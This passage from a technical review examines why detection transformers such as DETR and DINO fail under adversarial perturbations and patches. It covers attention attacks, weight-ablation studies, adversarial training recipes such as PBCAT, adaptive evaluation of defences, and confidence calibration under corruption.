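These are only a few example pictures, and even thousands of attention maps would show only that attention and detection fail together. A simplified example shows how one cause can produce both effects. Suppose the tokens for an elephant's head and body are both (2, 0), and the detector uses the first number as evidence of "elephant". If the query and key vectors equal the tokens, the attention score from the head token to the body token is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. A perturbation then changes the body token to (0, 2). This removes the body's evidence of "elephant" and also lowers the score to 0, so the head token attends less to the body token. The attention map looks broken even though the attention formula worked correctly on the tokens it received.

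There is no single harmful pattern in the attention maps, since attention spreads under masking and shrinks under noise. Attention can't be necessary for this kind of failure, because AFOG also caused YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN to fail, and they don't use it.

### Attacking one encoder layer at a time

Jayasundara and colleagues went further than observing attention. They chose how they wanted it to change and computed a perturbation to produce that change. In one experiment, they used their dispersion target, which makes a position's attention scores equal, on each of DETR-R50's six encoder layers separately and then on all six together:

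| Targeted layer | mAP |
|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 42.1 |
| Layer 1 | 3.60 |
| Layer 2 | 4.61 |
| Layer 3 | 7.36 |
| Layer 4 | 3.36 |
| Layer 5 | 2.57 |
| Layer 6 | 0.97 |
| All six | 1.03 |

Targeting any one layer makes the detector nearly useless, and targeting the last layer does the most damage. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute this to the last layer feeding the decoder directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because targeting layer 1, the furthest from the decoder, does more damage than targeting layer 2 or 3. The paper doesn't report how close each layer's scores came to the target, so layer 3 may be less important to detection or just harder to disrupt.

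The experiment is better evidence than the maps, but it has the same weakness, because the perturbation still passes through the backbone first. The dispersion target specifies new attention scores but not new values (the vectors that attention averages). In practice, the perturbation can't change the scores alone, because the scores and the values both come from the same altered tokens. When detection collapses, the cause could be the wrong attention weights, the damaged values or both.

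Jayasundara and colleagues argue that the weakness must lie in attention because perturbations aimed at four very different targets all caused a collapse. But all four perturbations also had to change the backbone's features, and the comparison with random noise doesn't show where in the detector the damage occurs.

In their transfer tests, perturbations computed to flatten DETR's attention scores also did serious damage to a DINO model with a ResNet-50 backbone, even though DINO's encoder has no such scores. This suggests that the perturbations also damage something else, and the features from the two models' similar backbones are an obvious candidate.

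### A proof about sensitivity

Jayasundara and colleagues partly motivate their attack with a result from *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020), which proved that dot-product attention, the kind DETR uses, has no global limit on its sensitivity to changes in its input.

A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number K such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most K times that amount. A convolution followed by ReLU is Lipschitz, because the convolution multiplies its input by fixed weights and ReLU never enlarges a difference. In attention, however, the weights depend on the input.

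The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the attention score is the product of two tokens:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(xᵢ xⱼ)

If xᵢ is 0, all its scores are 0 and all N tokens get equal weight. The rate at which outputᵢ changes as xᵢ changes is then

rate = variance of the tokens + 1/N

Take three tokens with values 0, R and −R. Their variance is 2R²/3, which gives these rates for the first token:

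| R | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

When R is 10, raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises its output from 0 to about 0.67. Because a larger R always gives a higher rate, no single K can cover every input.

However, the proof requires unbounded tokens, and pixel values are bounded. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite limit when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that bounding the inputs is not a significant limitation in practice. Castin, Ablin and Peyré point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that transformers also rescale tokens between layers, which bounds the inputs to every attention layer after the first.

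For bounded tokens, Castin and colleagues proved that the maximum sensitivity grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. Doubling the resolution of DETR's grid gives four times as many tokens, so this upper limit would double. On real text, the sensitivity of attention layers in BERT, a language model, grew more slowly, at about the fourth root. At that rate, four times as many tokens would raise it by only about 40%. To reach the square-root rate, Castin and colleagues had to construct inputs to the attention layer directly instead of using text. (The language model GPT-2 was an exception. Its sensitivity sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because longer texts produced larger tokens.)

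None of these measurements used images, so they don't show how close a photograph comes to the worst case. An attacker who can change only pixels may not be able to produce the most harmful tokens, since the backbone determines which tokens are possible.

A finite limit doesn't guarantee robustness either. If each of 50 convolutional layers could double a difference, the limit for the whole network would be 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion. So the proof doesn't show that DETR is easier to attack than a convolutional detector. It also doesn't cover the deformable attention in DINO's encoder, which doesn't use dot products between positions.

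### Damaging the detector instead of the image

In 2025, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, tested which parts of a detection transformer matter by disabling some of the weights inside them. They used trained versions of DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO and released their software as DeepDissect. The experiments covered four parts:

- the object queries;
- the encoder's attention;
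- the decoder's self-attention, through which the object queries exchange information;
- the decoder's cross-attention to the encoder's output.

In each part, they set a random 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of the weights to zero, repeating each test with 100 different selections. For the three kinds of attention, they zeroed weights in the matrices that produce the query, key and value vectors. They damaged all the layers at once, then in separate tests zeroed 30% of the attention weights in one layer at a time.

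They measured box accuracy by mean generalised IoU and class accuracy by the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. Before any damage, DETR scored 70.4 for boxes and 85.2 for classes, Deformable DETR 74.0 and 85.7, and DINO 81.3 and 84.9. Zeroing half the weights had these effects, in points:

| Damaged part | DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attention | boxes −39, classes −29 | about half DETR's loss | minor loss |
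| Decoder cross-attention | boxes −26, classes stable until the 50% level | boxes worse, classes unaffected | boxes worse, classes better |
| Decoder self-attention | almost no loss | almost no loss | more effect than in the other two |
| Object queries | boxes −9, classes about −5 | similar to DETR | almost no loss |

Hütten and colleagues damaged a trained DETR and found that it depends most on its encoder. This is compatible with the original DETR paper, where removing the encoder lowered mAP by only 3.9 points, because Carion and colleagues removed it before training, so the rest of the network could learn to work without it.

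Deformable DETR's object queries are more sensitive to light damage than DETR's. Zeroing 5% of their values lowered its score by about 6 points. When Hütten and colleagues deleted the learned content part of every query in DINO, class accuracy rose by 1.15 points. They also retrained DINO with this part fixed at zero, and it scored 81.1 for boxes and 86.9 for classes, compared with 81.6 and 85.5 for a normally trained copy. They conclude that the content part helps early in training and later becomes unnecessary.

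Hütten and colleagues attribute DINO's resilience to the training rule that uses the error in one decoder layer's boxes to correct the previous layer too. They did not retrain it without this rule, so DINO's denoising training or its method of choosing starting boxes might be responsible instead.

The small effect of damaging decoder self-attention may partly reflect how Hütten and colleagues scored class accuracy. One of the main jobs of this attention is to suppress duplicate boxes, but the F1-score leaves out predicted boxes that are not matched to a real object, so a second box on the same person wouldn't lower it. They suggest removing decoder self-attention to save computation, but they would first need to check the effect on mAP, which penalises duplicates.

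### Damaged weights and damaged images

Disabling part of a detector shows how much the detector relies on that part when the image is clean, but not whether difficult images cause failures by disrupting it. For example, a detector needs its camera cable and fails if the cable is cut, but fog can make it fail without damaging the cable.

DINO tolerates internal damage much better than DETR, but with the same type of backbone it scored lower under AFOG-V. This suggests that tolerance of internal damage does not protect a detector against damaged images. One possible reason is that DINO has learned to spread the same information over many layers. When some weights in one layer are missing, other layers can compensate, but a perturbation in the pixels can corrupt the information before it reaches any of them.

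The layer-by-layer attack probably does much more than disrupt attention in the layer it targets. Zeroing 30% of the attention weights in one of DETR's encoder layers changed class accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.1 points, whereas a perturbation aimed at the last encoder layer reduced mAP to below 1. The comparison is rough because the measures differ and random damage is much milder than damage chosen by an attacker.

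In both experiments, however, the later encoder layers mattered most. In DETR, encoder damage reduced box accuracy increasingly from layer four onwards. In Deformable DETR, only damage to the last encoder layer had a notable effect, a loss of 3.6 points. None of the DeepDissect experiments damaged the backbone, so they can't show whether it is more or less critical than attention.

### DETR's main query

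Zou and colleagues suggest that DETR's uneven use of its object queries is another internal weakness. They counted how many of DETR's predictions with confidence above 0.8 on the COCO validation set came from each query. One query made about 7.5% of them, compared with 1% if all 100 queries had contributed equally. This "main query" was number 71 in DETR-R50 and number 68 in DETR-R101.

Deleting the main query's output lowered DETR-R101's mAP from 43.5 to 36.7. (The paper leaves the corresponding row for DETR-R50 blank.) This 16% relative loss is larger than the query's share of predictions, perhaps because mAP weights every class equally. The main query contributes relatively little to "person", the most common class, and more to aeroplanes, trains, cats and bears.

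The deletion may overstate how much DETR depends on this query. Zou and colleagues removed the query's predictions after the decoder had finished. By then, the other queries had exchanged information with it, which may have kept them from detecting the same objects. If the researchers had removed the query before the decoder ran, another query might have detected some of those objects.

They suggest that the main query learned quickly at the start of training, was therefore matched to more objects, and received more of the training signal. To test this, they trained DETR-R50 on Pascal VOC for 50 epochs and measured the gradients over the next ten. Query 71 received by far the largest gradients. But it was already dominant in the model they started from, so the experiment can't show how it became dominant. The main query also tends to detect medium and large objects near the centre of the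 image. If many photographs have their subject there, a query that specialises in that area will make more predictions.

Zou and colleagues infer that depending on one query makes DETR more vulnerable to attack, but they didn't test this with an attack. Existing results allow a rough check. Deleting the main query lowers DETR-R101's score by 6.8 points, to 36.7, whereas AFOG lowers it by 38.3 points, to 5.2. An attack that only disabled the main query would therefore do less than a fifth of AFOG's damage, so AFOG must affect many other queries too. DINO also works without the learned content of its queries and is still easy to attack, so a detector can be vulnerable without depending heavily on one learned query.

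As a remedy, Zou and colleagues propose random query dropping, which leaves out some queries during training so that the others have to learn more. A DETR-R50 trained this way on Pascal VOC learned faster than the ordinary version and had a lower test loss after 30 epochs. They call the method a prototype and show only loss curves, not mAP or results under attack. Attacking both versions with gradually increasing budgets would test their inference directly, provided that query dropping had reduced the main query's share of the predictions.

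### How to separate the backbone from attention

Lovisotto and colleagues used a suitable method in their patch experiments, restoring a single token to its clean state. A perturbation across the whole image changes every token, but researchers could adapt the method by swapping features and attention weights between two runs of the detector.

They would run DETR-R50 on a clean photograph and on its attacked version, recording the backbone's features and all the encoder's attention weights each time. They would then run the encoder again with the features from one image and the attention weights from the other. Two of the four possible scores are already known from the dispersion attack:

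| | Clean attention weights | Attacked attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean features | 42.1 | unknown |
| Attacked features | unknown | 0.97 |

If clean features with attacked weights also scored close to 1, misdirected attention would be enough to break the detector. If attacked features with clean weights scored close to 1, the damaged features would be enough to break it, and correcting the encoder's attention weights would not restore the detections. Both could be true. Exchanging weights might itself cause errors, so the researchers should also try weights from an image with harmless random noise to check for this. The decoder has its own attention, which would need a similar test.

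Another control would use the fact that adding the same number to all of a position's attention scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. Researchers could compute a perturbation that raises all the scores equally, with the same budget as the dispersion attack. If detection collapsed while the attention weights stayed almost the same, the damage would have to come from the features.

A simpler test, though one that needs more compute, would be to train a DETR without an encoder, as Carion and colleagues did, and attack it alongside an ordinary DETR with the same backbone. The attacks should target the detectors' output, since one of them has no encoder attention. If accuracy fell at the same rate in both detectors as the attack budget increased, encoder attention would probably not be the main cause of the weakness.

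## Training detectors to resist attack

Adversarial training attacks a detector throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer on the attacked images. This makes detection transformers considerably more robust to attack, but it lowers their accuracy on ordinary photographs, and protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even after an attacker has made the most damaging change within the budget:

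minimise over θ: average over images of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the detector's weights, L is its training loss, and y is the correct set of classes and boxes. Suppose there were only two possible sets of weights:

| | Loss on clean images | Loss under the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Weights B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training would choose A. Adversarial training would choose B, although B does worse on clean images.

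Finding the maximum inside the brackets takes a lot of computation. Training with ten-step PGD runs the network forwards and backwards ten times to build a perturbation before each weight update. FreeAT needs less computation because it uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats this several times on the same images and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate.

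Adversarial training is harder for detectors than for classifiers. It takes more compute, since a COCO image of 800 by 1,333 pixels has 21 times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 images that classifiers often use. A detector's loss also covers both classes and boxes, so there are several ways to define the worst case. Adversarial training needs a lot of data too, and detection datasets are usually much smaller than classification datasets.

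### Why earlier defences looked robust

In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu retested three earlier defences on Pascal VOC with a budget of 8/255. One of them, AARD, had a reported average precision of 41.5 at an IoU threshold of 0.50 (AP50) under an attack on its class predictions. When Li, Chen and Hu used AARD's released code and model and changed only the PGD step size, its AP50 fell to 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of the same detector without any defence.

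The earlier tests had used steps as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8 and steps of 8, an attack that starts from the clean image can change each pixel value by only −8, 0 or 8. Steps of 2 allow nine different changes. AARD relies on a component that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones, and Li, Chen and Hu found that this component worked only when the perturbation was large. A series of small steps could evade it.

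The other two defences, MTD and CWAT, use special losses to generate the training attacks. Under the new test, MTD scored 19.6 and CWAT scored 21.0, while adversarial training with the ordinary detection loss scored 20.7, so the special losses helped little or not at all.

A defence needs to be tested against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. Li, Chen and Hu computed gradients through the whole defended detector and took 20 small attack steps, in three versions that targeted the classes, the boxes, or both. Some defences alter the image in a way that gives no useful gradient. The attacker can then apply the alteration when running the detector, but compute the gradient as if the alteration left the image unchanged.

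A defence can be much less effective against an attacker who knows about it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that blurs suspicious regions before detection. With this defence, Faster R-CNN scored 83.8 for people when the attacker had computed the patch on the undefended detector, but 58.8 when the attacker had designed the patch to evade the blurring. A broader evaluation, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also found that attacks adapted to existing patch defences can substantially bypass them.

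### Starting from a robust backbone

The three defences that Li, Chen and Hu retested had all started from ordinary backbones and used adversarial training only on the detection data. Their own recipe has two steps:

1. Start with a backbone that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet.
2. Train the whole detector on attacked images with FreeAT, using a learning rate for the backbone that is a tenth of the rate for the other parts.

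The lower learning rate for the backbone is important. On Pascal VOC, a Faster R-CNN trained with this recipe scored 32.2 under attack. With the full learning rate for the backbone it scored 21.2, little better than the 20.0 it scored with a backbone that had no adversarial pretraining. The higher rate probably erased most of the robustness the backbone had gained in pretraining. Training ten times longer from an ordinary backbone did not close the gap. Replacing FreeAT with full ten-step PGD raised the score only to 32.4 and took about ten times as long.

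Li, Chen and Hu then trained three detectors on COCO for 24 epochs, all with ResNet-50 backbones. DN-DETR is a detection transformer, while Faster R-CNN and FCOS are convolutional. The attacks had a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget in the attacks on undefended detectors. The last column gives the lowest score under the three attacks:

| Detector | Training | Clean mAP | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 |
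|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 41.4 | 61.9 | 0.2 |
| | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 28.4 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| | Adversarial, robust backbone | 31.8 | 49.1 | 27.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 40.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 24.4 | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| | Adversarial, robust backbone | 29.9 | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 41.9 | 60.9 | 1.4 |
| | Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 22.6 | 35.6 | 16.6 |
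| | Adversarial, robust backbone | 30.5 | 46.6 | 24.0 |

The robust backbone improves both clean and attacked scores compared with the older form of adversarial training. DN-DETR scores highest under attack, but only 1.9 points above Faster R-CNN. The objects it still detects are mostly large. Under the attack on classes, its mAP is 26.7 on large objects and 5.3 on small ones.

Training DN-DETR to resist attack lowers its mAP on clean images by 9.6 points, almost a quarter of its original score. If we average AP50 over clean and attacked images, the defended model does better than the ordinary one only when about a third or more of the images are attacked. The training might still be justified at a much lower attack rate in a system where missing one person would be a disaster.

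The score of 27.4 is also only an upper limit on the worst-case score, since other attacks could lower it further. All three attacks raise the detector's own losses. None targets the encoder's attention, as Jayasundara and colleagues did, or pushes every prediction towards "no object", as the vanishing attack AFOG-V does. On undefended detectors, changing the target sometimes lowered the score dramatically, so the defended DN-DETR should be tested against those attacks too.

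### Backbone or detector design

Li, Chen and Hu conclude that the backbone matters more for adversarial robustness than the rest of the detector. With robust ResNet-50 backbones, the three designs score between 25.2 and 27.7 under the attack on classes. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, which is about the same size, raises these scores by 4.3 points for DN-DETR, 6.5 for FCOS and 6.9 for Faster R-CNN.

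Part of this gain comes from better pretraining, which seems to account for most of DN-DETR's improvement. DN-DETR scored 27.7 with ResNet-50, 28.9 with a ConvNeXt-T pretrained using one adversarial method, and 32.0 with the same network pretrained using another.

They also tested their conclusion by redesigning the detectors. In DN-DETR, they added three blocks to the ConvNeXt backbone and reduced the encoder from six layers to three. The score under attack rose from 32.0 to 32.8, and the clean mAP rose from 34.2 to 34.7. This is some evidence that robustness doesn't depend on a deep encoder. But the backbone changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether encoder attention makes the detector weaker.

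Li, Chen and Hu attribute the backbone's importance to the way perturbations grow as they pass through the layers. If the early layers suppress a perturbation, the later ones have less to correct. They tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier by adversarially training only half of the network at a time. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the early half this way and 9.9% when they trained the later half. The result fits their explanation, although the later half of a classifier differs from a detection transformer's encoder and decoder.

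Both backbones in the experiments are convolutional, so the results don't show how well the recipe would work with a transformer backbone, such as Swin or the DINOv2 backbone in RF-DETR. The recipe also needs an adversarially trained backbone, or a lot of computation to make one. *PBCAT* leaves out the YOLO family because YOLO detectors use custom backbones, and no adversarially trained versions of them are available.

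### Training against patches and clothing

Training against patches also requires choosing where to put them. One method for classifiers tries several positions, then optimises the patch at the best one. In a detector, it would have to repeat this for every object. With seven objects, ten positions and ten optimisation steps, each weight update would take 7 × (10 + 10) = 140 passes through the network.

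*PBCAT* (2025) avoids this search. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random position within its box. The position is random so that the detector can't use the patch to locate the box. For DN-DETR, each side of the patch is 0.2 times the box's diagonal, or about 45 pixels for a person 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. The method divides the patch into smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes should affect the loss most. It also adds a perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

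The tests use three attacks that try to hide people. AdvPatch puts a square patch on each person, AdvTexture covers the clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT uses a pattern that resembles camouflage. The attacker had full access to the defended detectors. All the tests in the table were digital, with the clothing attacks rendered on a three-dimensional model of a person. These are the AP50 scores for people:

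| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | Recipe of Li, Chen and Hu | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | Recipe of Li, Chen and Hu | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Recipe of Li, Chen and Hu | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
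| | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |

Training against small perturbations gives DN-DETR some resistance to the patch attack but none to the two clothing attacks. PBCAT helps against all three, though AdvTexture still hides most people from DN-DETR. The paper also tested ten earlier patch defences on Faster R-CNN, and all scored 6.0 or less against the clothing attacks.

The scores also qualify the conclusion that detector design matters little. The three designs performed similarly under small perturbations, but without a defence DN-DETR is far more vulnerable to AdvPatch than the other two. This would fit the idea that a patch can attract a transformer's attention. However, DN-DETR is only one detection transformer, and an attack can also fail because its optimisation got stuck. That might explain why FCOS seems less robust to AdvPatch after adversarial training than before it. The PBCAT rows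 are not fully comparable, because Faster R-CNN was trained against patches with twice the maximum pixel change.

Most of PBCAT's benefit depends on combining its parts. After training on patches alone, Faster R-CNN scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly below its undefended score. Adding the whole-image perturbation raised the score to 72.8, and selecting parts of the patch by gradient raised it to 77.6.

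PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score only from 96.2 to 95.4 on INRIA Person, the photographs used for the AdvPatch test, but this dataset is too easy to show the full loss of clean accuracy. The recipe of Li, Chen and Hu lowers the score there by just 0.3 points, yet it lowers the same type of detector's AP50 on COCO by 12.9. Training DN-DETR on eight graphics processors takes 48 hours with PBCAT, compared with 32 with the other recipe.

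The choice of training attacks could probably be improved further. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that training on a mixture of strong attacks worked best. *LipSSD* (2026) warns that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack, perturbation budget and loss, which may limit its protection against other attacks. Certified defences, which guarantee that no change within a given budget causes a failure, are still at an early stage for detectors and work only for very small perturbations.

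### Defences for RF-DETR and the original DETR

Adversarial Spectrum Defense, the blurring defence by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, doesn't require retraining. It uses a wavelet transform to measure how strongly brightness varies within small regions at several scales. Adversarial patches tend to have unusually strong variation, so the defence blurs regions where the variation exceeds a threshold. An attacker can respond with a low-contrast patch, but adversarial training helps the detector resist that. On Faster R-CNN, blurring alone scored 58.8 against AdvPatch, adversarial training alone 55.5, and the two together 88.0. Each figure comes from the strongest adaptive attack the researchers tried.

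They also tested blurring without adversarial training on RF-DETR, one of the strongest current detection transformers. Blurring raised the score against AdvPatch from 72.7 to 89.2, which is encouraging, but the paper doesn't say which adaptive attack produced these scores. The choice of attack matters because the low-contrast patch lowered the defended score on Faster R-CNN by 13 points more than a direct attack did.

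The defence runs the detector on four versions of the image, blurred at different scales, and merges the boxes using NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.4. This increases Faster R-CNN's time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. For detection transformers, the merging step also brings back the risk that NMS will delete correct boxes in a crowd.

*KDAT* (Levi et al., 2025) instead trains a student model to match a teacher's features and predictions, so that a patch changes the student's output less. Levi et al. report that this improved DETR and Faster R-CNN by 10 to 15 points of mAP on attacked images and by 2 to 4 points on clean ones. On images with printed patches, the gain over an undefended model was 22 points. An improvement on clean images would be a major advantage over the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu. The headline gains are not broken down by whether the attacker knew the defence, so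 they are not directly comparable with the adaptive results for PBCAT.

### Combining a transformer with a convolutional detector

Nazeri and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of detectors, because perturbations computed on DETR transferred less well to Faster R-CNN than to other versions of DETR. If an attack breaks only one detector, another can still find the objects.

However, low transfer only shows that a perturbation made for one detector does limited damage to the other. An attacker who knows about both can look for a perturbation that breaks both:

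maximise over |δ| ≤ ε: L_transformer(x + δ) + L_convolutional(x + δ)

This is harder than attacking one detector, since the same pixels have to serve two purposes, but nothing about low transfer makes it impossible.

The rule for combining the detections also matters. If the system accepts a box from either detector, an attacker has to fool both to hide a person, but only one to make the system report a person who isn't there. Requiring both detectors to agree would reverse this, making false alarms harder to cause and missed objects easier.

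The closest tests of such combinations come from image classification. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a similar defence for classifiers and considers attackers with access to the models separately from those without it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three systems that flag attacked images and raised an alarm if any of them did. The attack targeted whichever system rated the image most likely to have been attacked, and the combination was not much more secure than its parts. Images that fooled one system often fooled the others.

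Newer results also weaken the assumption that attacks transfer poorly between convolutional and transformer models. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches computed on Deformable DETR fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while patches computed on YOLO detectors fooled Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time. An attacker who wants to fool both could do well by computing patches only on Deformable DETR. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches designed for convolutional detectors fooled transformer classifiers in 40% to almost 100% of cases, depending on the model.

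Adversarially trained detectors are still vulnerable to perturbations computed on other detectors. Li, Chen and Hu adversarially trained several detectors with robust ResNet-50 backbones. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN lowered DN-DETR's AP50 from 49.1 to 33.9, and perturbations computed on DN-DETR itself lowered it to 27.7, so the transferred attack caused 71% of the drop that the direct attack did. Li, Chen and Hu also found that attacks transfer more easily between detector designs than between backbones. Combining detectors with different backbones is therefore a better choice than pairing DETR with a Faster R-CNN that has the same ResNet-50.

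Comparing the outputs of two models could still help reveal an attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* tests 30 pairs, each with one model that detects objects and one that outlines them, and treats disagreement between the two as a sign of attack. This could catch an attacker who knows about only one model, but an attacker who knows about both could try to make them give the same wrong answer.

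### Occlusion, corruption and augmentation

Resistance to small perturbations need not carry over to other difficult images. A training budget of 4/255 limits changes to 4 steps per pixel value, whereas impulse noise or a black square can change a value by up to 255. PBCAT's patches change each value by at most 64 steps, or 32 for DN-DETR, so much of the object remains visible underneath. The results for DN-DETR show that protection against perturbations may not even extend to adversarial clothing.

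Li, Chen and Hu did not test their trained detectors on occlusion or ordinary corruption, and neither did *PBCAT*. A loss of 9.6 points on clean images would lower DN-DETR's score in fog from 20.7 to 19.1, even if adversarial training raised the share of clean accuracy it kept there from 50% to 60%.

Studies of classifiers also suggest treating robustness to attack separately from robustness to unfamiliar images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews research in which transformers were not inherently harder to attack than convolutional networks with the same training, but did generalise better to unfamiliar images. That research attributed the better generalisation mainly to attention.

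Real images can combine an attack with ordinary degradation. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches that were not designed for detectors lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 36.9 to 33.6, but adding noise to them lowered it to 20.9. The paper's table has no scores for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions alone could halve Faster R-CNN's score.

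Augmentation is a more direct remedy for occlusion and corruption, but the best evidence for it comes from a convolutional detector, Faster R-CNN, which benefited from training on images with pasted objects and on painted copies of its training images. Detection transformers might benefit as much, since they often use the same backbones, or they might benefit less because DETR's long training already exposes it to many variations of each photograph. Training DN-DETR with and without each augmentation, then testing it on real occlusion and on corruptions left out of its training, would settle how much each one helps and take much less computation than adversarial pretraining.

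## What the results mean for deployed systems

A deployed system acts on a detector's confidence scores. A car might brake for a person reported at 0.5 or higher but not for one reported at 0.3. mAP is little help in judging such a rule, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave mAP unchanged but put almost every person below the car's braking threshold.

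### What a confidence score should mean

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection on unfamiliar kinds of images, gives the example of predictions with a score of 0.8, which should be correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure of failure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It sorts the boxes into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its precision:

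D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |precision_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes in two bins:

| Boxes | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 51 (85%) |
| 40 | 0.40 | 24 (60%) |

The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 on a scale of 0 to 100. The detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. If fog pushes the whole second bin below the system's cut-off, the error falls to 5, even though the detector finds 51 objects instead of 75. D-ECE does not count missed objects because they have no score.

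Something similar happened when Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-DETR*, tested three detection transformers on ordinary and degraded images. (UP-DETR is a version of DETR with extra pretraining.)

| Detector | Change in images | mAP | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | COCO → corrupted COCO | 44.0 → 23.9 | 12.8 → 10.8 |
| DINO | COCO → corrupted COCO | 49.0 → 27.3 | 15.5 → 13.2 |
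| UP-DETR | COCO → corrupted COCO | 37.1 → 19.9 | 25.5 → 27.5 |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes → Cityscapes with fog | 26.8 → 17.3 | 13.8 → 19.5 |

Two of the three detectors lost almost half their mAP on corrupted COCO images but were better calibrated. In fog, both calibration and mAP got worse. Confidence scores therefore do not always fall when detections become less reliable. In He's occlusion experiment, they did not fall even when the target was almost completely hidden.

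In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) report a much larger calibration error for the original DETR. They trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and darkness. DETR's calibration error was 44 in clear weather and 58 at night. Faster R-CNN's error ranged from 20 to 28, and the errors of the three YOLO models stayed below 3.

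These figures are weak evidence about detection transformers in general, because this DETR performed poorly even in clear weather. Its average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.50 was 28, compared with 56 to 68 for the other detectors. This may be because Mahin and colleagues trained every detector with a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate DETR's designers used for its transformer.

The YOLOs' errors may also be low partly because of how many boxes the calculation includes. If a detector returns 950 boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong, and 50 boxes that are overconfident by 0.2, its error is only about 1. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) likewise finds that post-processing a detector's raw output significantly affects its calibration.

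### One useful score per object

One-to-one matching causes a distinct calibration problem in detection transformers. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) show that training favours one meaningful score per object and pushes the other queries' scores towards zero, even when their boxes fit the object well.

They also derive the score that minimises a query's expected loss when it is uncertain which query the matching will choose:

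best score = P / (P + w(1 − P))

P is the probability that the matching assigns the query to a real object, and w is the weight of "no object" in the loss. DETR uses a weight of 0.1, which gives these scores:

| P | Best score if w = 1 | Best score if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

DETR's loss gives "no object" less weight than the object classes, so a query with a 10% chance of being the right one should score 53%. With equal weights, the score would match the probability. Overconfidence in uncertain cases therefore comes partly from the loss. These numbers do not apply directly to Deformable DETR, which uses a different classification loss.

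Park and colleagues point out that a low score can indicate either uncertainty about whether a shape is a person or a suppressed duplicate box on someone who is plainly there. The duplicate does no harm if another query detects the same person with a high score, but it matters to a system that treats every low-scoring box as a measure of risk or lowers its threshold to find more people.

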